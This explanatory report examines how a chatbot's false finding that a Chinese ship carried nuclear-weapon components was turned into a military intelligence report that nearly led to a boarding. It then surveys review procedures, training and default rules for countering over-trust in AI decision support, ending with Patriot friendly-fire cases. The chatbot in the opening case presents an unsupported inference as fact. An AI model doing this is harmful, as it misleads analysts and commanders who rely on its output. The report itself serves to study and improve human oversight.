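Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's account. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within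 the military. Forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Officials checked the basis of the report only shortly before the planned operation, found the mistake and cancelled the operation.

The whole account rests on anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. The news agency Report (2026) and the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's article *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* both follow CNN's attributions closely.

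| Claim | CNN's anonymous sources for it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One |

The claim about a war is therefore one person's judgement. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that there is too little public evidence to say whether the operation would have led to a confrontation, and that the ship's name and the exact date are not public. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

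Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says it was also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". But pasting secret intelligence into a public chatbot would have been a serious security breach as well as an analytical mistake.

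It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. Many news reports call it a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The model may have invented an item of cargo, or it may have misread a real one. A reviewer could catch an invented item just by opening the manifest, but catching a misread one might require someone who knows how nuclear equipment appears on a shipping document.

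The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike. They also want investigators to look at any similar cases that are not yet public, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). The Pentagon is not known to have replied publicly, and no inspector general is known to have opened an inquiry.

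### How the standard format removed the warning signs

The analyst had the earliest chance to catch the error, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the intelligence on the manifest. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew the answer was wrong. An honest analyst could easily have missed it. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites a Princeton paper which found that a popular chatbot's default replies affected people much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". If the analyst already suspected the ship, an agreeable answer would have seemed to confirm the suspicion. This is only a possibility, because the question the analyst typed is not public.

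The formatting step made the error harder for everyone else to see. A chat window shows the question and makes it obvious that a machine wrote the answer. It also shows any hedges, which a rewrite can easily remove, for example by changing "these parts could be consistent with centrifuge production" to "the cargo includes centrifuge parts".

Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) describes the effect as a laundering of authority. Someone reading a chatbot's answer knows to be cautious, but the next person receives an ordinary report from an analyst and assumes that a person has worked through the sources. That used to be reasonable, because writing a standard report took an analyst some time. AI can now produce the same layout in seconds without anyone doing that work.

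In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She says AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source.

A second analyst or a release officer could have stopped the report before it circulated, but it is not known whether anyone had that job. The planners who received it could have asked for the manifest. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says commanders instead treated the report as accurate and began preparing to board.

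Human oversight worked at the last step, when people stopped the operation. But officials may have looked more closely because boarding a ship from a nuclear-armed country is unusually risky. A false sentence about a warehouse in a routine summary might never be checked as closely.

Nobody has published a count of such errors. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* summarises the impressions of CNN's sources, who said that AI puts pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster and that younger analysts are more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence, but if even one in a million led to a false finding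 in a report, there would have been dozens of false findings.

### Checking one claim at a time

It is much better to split the report into separate claims and check each one against its source. A reviewer who instead reads the whole report and asks whether it seems right is mostly judging the prose.

1. Open the cited source. The document has to exist, and the reviewer needs the original, because a chatbot's summary may contain the same mistake as the draft.
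2. Confirm that it supports the claim. The reviewer finds the exact passage and compares names, dates and quantities. A real document with a relevant title may still say something else.
3. Separate evidence from inference. "The manifest lists pump parts" is evidence, while "the parts are for centrifuges" is an inference and needs its own reasons.
4. Look for a source that doesn't derive from the first. For cargo, this could be a port inspection or a photograph of the crates.
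5. Label the use of AI. The label should name the tool, say which passages it wrote and say who opened the sources. The question and the original answer should stay with the report.

In the invented example, the check would give these results:

| Claim in the draft | What the source says | What the report can say |
|---|---|---|
| The cargo includes centrifuge components | The manifest lists "centrifugal pump parts" | The manifest lists centrifugal pump parts |
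| The buyer supplies the nuclear programme | The buyer once bid for a contract | The buyer once bid for a contract |
| An intercepted call confirms the shipment | The call mentions a delivery but no ship | Nothing, unless other evidence links the call to this ship |
| The ship is supporting the nuclear programme | No source says this | Possible, but unsupported by the documents |

The corrected report gives some reason to find out more about the buyer but no reason to board the ship.

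If a report makes 20 claims and each takes three minutes to check, the review takes an hour. A reviewer with less time should start with the claims that would cancel the operation if they were false. For the Chinese ship, that was the claim about what cargo it carried. Its route and owner could have been checked later.

If a source is too secret for the reviewer to open, the reviewer can ask the office that collected the intelligence whether the sentence represents it fairly. If nobody can check in time, the claim should be marked as unchecked in the report.

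Checking the draft's claims also won't reveal what the draft leaves out. The next line of the manifest might show that the pumps are for a desalination plant. The reviewer should therefore read the whole manifest and ask what evidence would point to an innocent explanation.

A label is useful only if it is specific. If every report is marked "AI-assisted", readers will soon stop noticing the words. A commander who reads "A chatbot identified the cargo, and no analyst has checked the manifest" knows to question the cargo identification.

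### What US intelligence standards require

Most of this check predates chatbots. The main US standards for written analysis are set by two directives from the Director of National Intelligence that have changed little since 2015. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and distinguish intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires them to cite their sources and describe anything that affects a source's credibility.

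ICD 203 also defines its probability terms numerically. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. These ranges can help a reader spot a weak chain of reasoning. Suppose the conclusion about the ship requires three things to be true: the parts fit centrifuges, the buyer works for the nuclear programme and this shipment is for that work. If each is "likely" and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is between 17% and 51%, which ranges from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance".

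A number can also make a judgement look more precise than it is. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, a summary of an essay by an unnamed author, recalls that President Obama's advisers gave different estimates in 2011 of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. The author imagines an AI system combining their views into a probability of 63.7%, which would hide the disagreement and the reasons for it. ICD 203 partly addresses this problem by separating the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement.

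If the analyst's report had followed both directives, its claim about nuclear components would have needed a citation that a reader could open, and a missing citation would have been a warning. It is not publicly known whether the report had citations. It is also unclear whether the report was finished analysis, which the directives cover, or a raw report passing on new information.

The directives have a weakness when a chatbot writes the report, because they mainly specify what the report must contain, and a chatbot can produce all of it, including endnotes and the phrase "moderate confidence". An analyst is supposed to weigh the sources before writing that phrase, but a model may write it because similar reports usually include it. ICD 203 requires a description of the methods behind the analysis, which arguably covers the use of a chatbot, but an explicit label for chatbot-written text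 would remove the doubt.

A realistic rule would be that nobody launches an operation based on a claim until a person has traced it to its source. The senators' letter goes further and says that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", but no review can guarantee that.

### When several sources are really one

Circular reporting happens when one claim reaches a reader by several routes and seems to have several independent sources. For example, outlets in at least six languages have described the incident with the Chinese ship, but their accounts go back to CNN's investigation and its four anonymous sources. The senators' letter cites public reports too, so it doesn't confirm the story independently.

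Details also changed as the story spread. TechRadar attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different people, while Report attributes both to one. TechRadar's introduction mentions nuclear arms on board, although CNN reported only components. A chatbot asked to summarise the coverage could easily count these articles as separate confirmations and repeat the more dramatic version.

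Copies of a report add no evidence, just as repeated approvals of one target record add none. If one report raises the chance that a claim is true from 5% to 17%, two more independent reports of the same strength raise it to 77%, but two copies of the first report leave it at 17%.

An AI-written report can create the same problem inside an intelligence agency. Once it is in a database, another analyst's chatbot may retrieve it and cite it as intelligence, and the original analyst may then find a second report that seems to confirm the first. To prevent this, even if the boarding is cancelled, someone still has to withdraw the false report and tell everyone who received it, including anyone who has already quoted it.

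### Why a second chatbot may repeat the error

Asking another model to check the draft is quick, but the second model can repeat the first one's error, just as an AI target check can when it rereads the old database entry. If one model misinterprets the phrase "centrifugal pump parts", another may too, especially if they share training data or the second one sees the draft first.

Suppose two models each misidentify the cargo in 100 of 1,000 manifests, and give the same wrong answer whenever both fail on the same manifest. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 820 manifests and be wrong on ten of those, or 1.2%. If the second model repeats 60 of the first one's errors, they will agree on 920 and be wrong on 60, or 6.5%. Agreement still helps in the second case, but the error rate among matching answers is more than five times as high.

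The essay summarised by Head Topics calls the wider danger "synthetic consensus". Its author expects US agencies to rely on the same underlying models, so several assessments could agree because they share a source of error. This prediction is plausible if the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

A second model is more useful for finding evidence than for giving a second opinion on the answer. The reviewer can give it the documents without the draft and ask for the exact passages that describe the cargo, including any that suggest an innocent use. A person then has to read those passages in the original documents and, if the manifest is still unclear, ask someone who knows the equipment.

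## Review procedures that reduce over-trust

A human reviewer who starts from the software's answer can repeat its mistakes, much as a second chatbot asked to check a report can make the same mistake as the first. Several procedures are meant to make the human check more independent. Some hide the software's answer at first or bring in another person, while others require the reviewer to look for evidence, give reasons or practise on cases where the software failed.

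A good review procedure has to help people rely on AI appropriately, not just make them suspicious of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

The main experiments tested students and online workers, and a few tested pilots and pathologists. Kahn and colleagues say there is still little evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI, so applying these results to a strike cell or a watch floor involves some guesswork.

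### Judging a cue before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest safeguard is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. An analyst would see the drone image without the software's yellow box, write "civilian lorry, fairly sure", and only then see the software's label.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. A further group had no AI.

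| | AI advice shown at once | Advice delayed, on request or after own answer | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Made the best full replacement when the AI was wrong | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| Chose the right ingredient across all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The three designs clearly helped people resist wrong advice about which ingredient to remove. On the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement, the share of people who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The three designs also did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

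The last row of the table shows that overall accuracy hardly changed, even though people caught many more of the AI's errors. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people's accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The designs seem to have made people reject some good advice too. A strike cell might accept that trade-off because a wrong strike is much worse than an unnecessary check, but a rescue watch might not.

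People also disliked the designs that helped them, and those who trusted the AI more and liked their version of the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A command that chooses between two interfaces by asking operators which they prefer could therefore pick the more dangerous one. The benefit on the full decision went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Experts who make their own judgement first can still be swayed by an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final one. They gave almost equal weight to both estimates, so an expert who first said 30% and then saw the AI's 70% would typically end up near 50%. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their answer better or worse. The people in the simulated drone missions also answered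 before hearing the robot, and more than half still gave way when it disagreed.

Recording the analyst's first answer is most useful if a disagreement with the software leads to further checking. If the analyst writes "lorry" and the software labels the object "missile launcher", the analyst should look at more of the video or ask for another pass by the drone, rather than compromise on "probable launcher".

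The form also needs a "can't tell" box. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people in which those without AI advice declined to judge 35% of the time, compared with 1% for those who received it. Offering money for accuracy raised the second figure to only 7%. If an analyst records "can't tell" before the label appears, there is at least evidence that the image alone was not enough.

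A 30-second first look at each of 5,000 cues would take 2,500 minutes, or 17% of the working time of the 20 reviewers in the earlier example. It also wouldn't help them find boats that the software never flagged. To find those, a watchstander would have to study part of the traffic picture with the alerts switched off.

### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 wrong cues, one after the other, and each misses 20. If they make their mistakes independently, the second misses four of the 20 that the first missed, so 4% of the wrong cues pass both. If the second instead misses 70% of those 20, 14% pass both.

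Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 errors, and the second misses 14 of the 20 that the first misses. Together they catch 86%. A command that tests each reviewer separately could easily assume that together they catch 96%, as they would if their misses were independent. To find the combined rate, the command has to compare which errors each reviewer misses.

Two reviewers' mistakes will probably overlap a lot if both read the same target folder, see the same AI label or know each other's verdict. In a blind second review, the second reviewer doesn't see the first reviewer's verdict. Ideally, the second reviewer also works from a different source and sees the AI's label only at the end.

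Skitka's NASA report describes a test of two-person crews, though the second person was not a blind reviewer. In the simulated flight task with gauges and waypoints, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems in any spare time. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

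The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. On average, the participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people had each missed 31% independently, a pair would have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events. The sums may have distracted the co-pilots, and both students in a pair saw the same announcements on the same screen. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a colleague at the next desk, but much weaker evidence against a separate blind review.

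Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if each reviewer relies on the other to be careful. For example, if each reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to 40%, and the second still misses 70% of the wrong cues that the first misses, 28% of wrong cues pass both reviews, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer.

Commands also need a rule for disagreements. If either reviewer can stop a cue, and each wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, together they could reject almost 10%. Sending split decisions to a third person would save some of those good cues but take longer. The second review doubles the staff time, though it adds little delay if both people work at once. At ten minutes each, blind second reviews of the 250 most serious cues in a 5,000-cue shift would take 2,500 minutes, the same as a 30-second first look at every cue.

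### Practice on real failures

Skitka's crew experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second learned that they had to. The third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants in every group saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the order to check had any effect. Teaching people about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. An hour's briefing on automation bias may therefore be worthwhile for new analysts, but they would still follow some wrong instructions and miss events.

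Letting people experience an aid's failures may reduce over-trust more than telling them that it can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, one group saw it detect all ten faults, while the other saw it miss two.

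The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The experiment was tiny, and these percentages are about eight people out of 10 and two out of 11.

When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practised group missed it too. The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the practised group had learned in practice. Practice is valuable to a command because the first real failure there might lead to a sunken boat or a strike on a school.

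However, the students who had seen missed alarms watched for more of them but didn't check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, practice on wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses, but not the periods when the aid raised no alarm. A watch team should therefore practise on both a vessel that the software failed to flag and one that it flagged wrongly.

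Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected people more strongly than reliable operation did. A short training exercise might therefore offset some of the trust built up over weeks of good results, but a few dramatic failures could also make people reject good advice, an effect Bahner and colleagues did not measure. If the software fails once in 100 cues and the exercise makes it fail once in five, instructors should tell trainees the real rate.

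Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, in individuals or in teams. The training experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some errors remained in every trained group. It is less clear how long the gains last, because Bahner and colleagues tested people in the same session as their practice.

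The practice in that experiment took three 20-minute sessions, on top of several hours spent learning the system. A military version could use real cases, such as tanks in snow, a duplicated AIS track and the old classification of the Minab school. *Bias Vs. Bots*, an article on officer training, proposes exercises in which leaders have to work with disrupted and distorted information. Real failures from the command's own software would show officers which mistakes to expect, though the fictional operation used in the article is convenient for teaching. Instructors can also plant known errors in live work, both to train people in review and to measure how well the review works.

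### Written reasons and accountability

Many organisations ask people to explain why they overrode the software but not why they accepted its advice. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that this makes disagreeing more work and turns the software's answer into the default. An analyst with 40 cues left and 20 minutes until the end of the shift can avoid the paperwork by accepting every cue. Asking for a reason in both cases removes that incentive.

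The evidence that accountability improves checking is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka's group in which people who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds than those who had to answer only for the tracking task or for nothing. But in an experiment with professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. One possible reason is that the pilots already felt responsible for the aircraft.

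The results from Skitka's group suggest that it matters what people are accountable for. If superiors judge analysts by the number of targets they produce, as a source in Gaza described, the analysts are accountable for speed. The experiment with the "I don't know" option also suggests this, because people whose pay depended on accuracy were more likely to override the AI's advice and gave more accurate answers when it was available.

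A trial of written reasons would need to separate the effect of writing them from the effect of deciding on each item individually. Most commercial AI writing tools let people accept suggestions in a batch. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 129 students decided on eight AI writing suggestions one at a time, and a randomly chosen half also had to justify each decision. A command could run the same comparison by having analysts review old target folders. If deciding one at a time provides most of the benefit, the command can remove the "accept all" button without requiring analysts to write reasons.

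Writing reasons for 5,000 cues, at one minute each, would take 35% of the 20 reviewers' time. It makes more sense to ask for written reasons only when a cue is about to reach a commander or lead to a boat being sent out.

Written reasons can fail when reviewers paste in a stock phrase or restate the software's argument. As the cadets with the robot adviser showed, people can also give sincere reasons after an adviser has changed their minds. A stricter rule would require one fact that the reviewer found outside the software's output, with its source and date. For example, a reviewer could write "Two patrol boats at the pier in Tuesday's image", which the next reviewer could check, but not "Consistent with Maven classification".

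### Looking for evidence that the cue is wrong

Doctors and pilots have long used procedures that interrupt a quick judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, a deliberate pause before a diagnosis and a requirement to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting one. It also warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

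In a strike cell, a reviewer could be required to spend ten minutes looking for evidence that a building is civilian, such as a sign, a playground or an online listing. On a watch floor, the reviewer would ask what a silent fishing vessel's track would look like if the crew were in trouble.

A specific search of this kind would probably work better than a general order to verify, which did not help Skitka's students, though this is still an inference. Finding the evidence may also not be enough. In the life-support experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had usually checked more of the relevant data throughout the session than those who missed it (89% versus 49%), but about one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to disprove it. Reviewers should therefore record on the review form what they found and whether it fits the AI's answer,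 because those students could truthfully have ticked a box marked "checked".

A search for contrary evidence also needs a limit. Almost any military site has something ambiguous nearby, and a reviewer who searches long enough can find a reason to doubt every target. Before the search starts, the command should decide which findings would stop the action and which would only lower confidence.

### Tools that question the reviewer

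Jovchevski and colleagues propose building such a search into the software. They describe two tools that add what they call epistemic friction, an obstacle that makes people think before they accept an answer.

A reflection machine asks the reviewer questions. It might ask why the system produced this cue, what else could explain it or what information is missing. A defeater presents a reason to doubt the cue. An undercutting defeater challenges the data behind the answer, while a rebutting defeater offers evidence for a different answer. For the Minab school, they could have looked like this:

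| Tool | What the reviewer might have seen |
|---|---|
| Reflection machine | "What would this building look like if it were no longer part of the base?" |
| Undercutting defeater | "Nobody has confirmed this classification since the wall appeared." |
| Rebutting defeater | "An Iranian business directory lists a school at this address." |

Jovchevski and colleagues think that rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a conclusion is false, are better suited to countering automation bias. The Minab strike gives this view some support, because commanders reportedly went ahead despite general warnings about old records. A warning that the site was a school would have been much harder to ignore.

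Their paper is a philosophical argument and includes no experiment. It answers several objections, including that the questioning tool might have biases of its own. They reply that this risk is smaller because a reflection machine asks questions and doesn't supply facts. This is only partly convincing, since a question can push someone towards an answer. For example, "Could the target leave before you finish checking?" is a fair question, but it favours striking now. Defeaters supply facts, so the reviewer has to check those too.

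Another objection is that reviewers will learn to click through the questions. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that the tool vary its questions and respond to what the reviewer writes. They also warn that the reviewer and a conversational tool may adapt to each other until the questions are no longer challenging. Too many defeaters could also overload reviewers, who may then ignore them all.

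Finally, reflection takes time. They say reflection machines aren't suitable when someone has to decide within seconds, and suggest using them at stages of a military operation where a person has the authority and time to judge. They don't intend the tool to be another layer of approval. For a deliberate target, a good moment would be before the target folder reaches the lawyer. For a missile launcher about to drive into a tunnel, the cell may have time for one question at most.

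### Showing uncertainty and the age of sources

Displaying the software's uncertainty has had disappointing results as a remedy for over-trust. In the experiment with meals, one group saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever that confidence was low. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and the one that saw only the explanation.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised online experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures with AI help. The researchers tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty, and answers that only implied the solution. Warnings changed people's knowledge of the AI's limits more readily than their behaviour. Making the advice harder to use could change how much people relied on it overall without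 helping them tell good advice from bad.

A rise in correct decisions doesn't prove that a new display has solved the problem of over-trust. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged market listings with an AI that evaluated photographs and written specifications. The experiment scored the final decisions and separately counted how often people followed right and wrong advice.

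An invented example shows why the separate counts matter. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and reviewers follow 80% of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. They will be correct 62% of the time. If a new display leads them to follow 90%, they will be correct 66% of the time but will catch half as many of the AI's errors. A command that looked only at accuracy would think its reviewers had become better at checking.

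Showing sources is more promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also summarises a study of language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. When the answers cited sources, people relied less on the incorrect ones. A reviewer can check a citation against the original, but has nothing to look up when given only a score such as "72% confident".

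The age of a source should be easy to act on for the same reason, though this is an inference from failures such as Minab. The display should show when someone last confirmed the fact, not when someone copied the record into Maven. If a conclusion depends on several sources, the date of the oldest essential one matters most, and a source with no known date should count as old.

Reviewers can read the date on a record in seconds, but they may stop noticing it. A firmer rule would block a planned strike on a building if nobody has confirmed the building's use within a set period. Commands would need different time limits for different facts, since a ship's position may be useless after an hour while a harbour wall stays in place for decades. Getting a new image may take hours or days, so a commander who can't wait would have to waive the rule under their own name for that one target, instead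 of approving a batch of old records.

### Giving grave and doubtful cues more time

A command cannot apply all these procedures to every cue, so it needs rules for deciding which cues get a longer review. Suppose reviewers have ten hours for 1,000 cues, of which 100 could lead to deaths and 900 are routine. Suppose also that 5% of the cues in each group are wrong, and that a missed error does 100 times as much harm in the first group as in the second.

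| | Equal time | Longer review for grave cues |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each grave cue | 36 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Time for each routine cue | 36 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Share of errors caught, grave and routine | 20% and 20% | 60% and 10% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 42.5 |
| Harm from those errors | 436 | 240.5 |

The longer review lets through slightly more errors, but they cause much less harm. A command that counts only errors would therefore think the new rule had made things worse. The catch rates here are invented, and the reduction in harm depends on how much a reviewer can achieve with the extra time.

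The sorting rule should depend more on the consequences of an error than on the software's confidence, because the worst errors may come with high confidence scores. The Minab site had a long-standing military classification, so it might have passed quickly under a rule that sent only low-confidence cues for longer review. A rule based on consequences would have sent it for longer review because a missile strike can't be undone.

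Every proposed strike is grave by that standard, so a strike cell also needs to sort strikes by how uncertain the evidence is. Reasonable grounds for a longer review include an old or undated essential source, a conclusion that rests on one source, disagreement between sensors, and conditions new to the software, such as the first snow of winter. A watch floor could move any cue that may involve danger to life to the front of the queue, even if it is labelled "illegal fishing".

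Some serious errors will still end up among the routine cues, so reviewers should fully check a random sample of those cues, including some that the software didn't flag. If 4,500 routine cues contained 45 errors, a full check of 100 random cues would find one error on average. That is too few to protect anyone directly, but repeating the check over several weeks would show whether the sorting rule was sending too many errors to quick review.

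### Matching the safeguard to the time available

The time estimates below are rough. "Tested" means an experiment has measured the safeguard's effect, though none of those experiments used working military or control-room operators. "Inferred" means the recommendation is based on related experiments, calculations or past failures.

| Time available | Safeguard | Extra time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
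| Minutes | Record an answer before seeing the AI's | About 30 seconds per cue | Tested on online workers, with fewer wrong choices followed on one step; pathologists still moved halfway to the AI |
| Minutes | Answer one specific question about contrary evidence | 1 to 2 minutes per cue | Inferred; a general "Verify" prompt failed with students |
| Minutes | Give grave or doubtful cues a longer review | None overall, if routine cues get less | Inferred |
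| Hours | Blind second review from a separate source | Doubles the staff time | Inferred; student pairs who shared a task did no better than individuals |
| Hours | Write a reason for accepting, with an outside fact | 1 minute or more per cue | Inferred; accountability helped in one experiment but not with pilots |
| Hours | Full search for contrary evidence, with defeaters if available | 10 minutes to an hour per cue | Inferred |
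| Days | Get a new image when an essential source is old | Hours to days per target | Inferred |
| Days, before going on duty | Practise on both missed and wrong cues | About an hour, plus refreshers | Practice on missed alarms tested on 23 students, with fewer omissions at first; the combination is inferred |
| Days, before going on duty | Teach people about both kinds of error | Up to an hour | Tested on students, with fewer commission errors but no fewer omissions |

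## Who may accept, override or stop, and what the rules require

A check is useful only if the reviewer can act on what it finds. An analyst who spots a playground beside a supposed barracks needs the authority to hold the strike and a way to reach whoever is about to launch it. Commands settle both in advance, often without treating them as part of the review.

### What happens when nobody objects

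A command can require approval for each action, so that nothing proceeds without a response, or let each action proceed unless someone vetoes it. The choice matters most when reviewers run out of time. Suppose software produces 1,000 cues, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check only 700, chosen at random. Of the cues they check, they reject 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 10% of the right ones.

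| Default | Wrong cues acted on | Right cues not acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens without approval | 28 | 333 |
| Action goes ahead unless vetoed | 58 | 63 |

With equally good reviewers in both cases, requiring approval stops 30 more wrong cues but leaves 270 right ones waiting. A strike cell planning attacks on buildings can usually wait, but a ship under missile attack can't. A rescue watch that let unread distress alerts lapse would leave people in the water.

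The US Army and Navy set different defaults for two similar air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and guide interceptors towards them. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out threats and a person fires. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person halts it. Both can fire, so neither is purely decision support, but an operator in semi-automatic mode does much the same job as someone reviewing cues from decision-support software.

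### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and judged that Patriot stopped eight of them and probably the ninth.

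In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe, a device that answers a radio challenge with a code) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

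The crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. Most of the failures it describes came earlier:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and a Tornado coming in to land met them.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.
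- The crew lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

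A second Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of the system's human factors, reports 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were against missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

That is a base-rate problem as well as a training problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews mistakenly engaged two of them, or roughly 0.005%. But because there were only nine real targets in the whole campaign, those two errors reduced Patriot's precision to 82%, meaning that almost one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. The error rate for each radar track is unknown, because one flight could pass several of the 60 or so batteries. These figures also leave out any aircraft that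 the system misclassified but nobody fired at.

The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol for the Patriot missile system made sense for heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq, where there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board called for more operator control. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had already recommended running the system manually and avoiding autonomous fire units.

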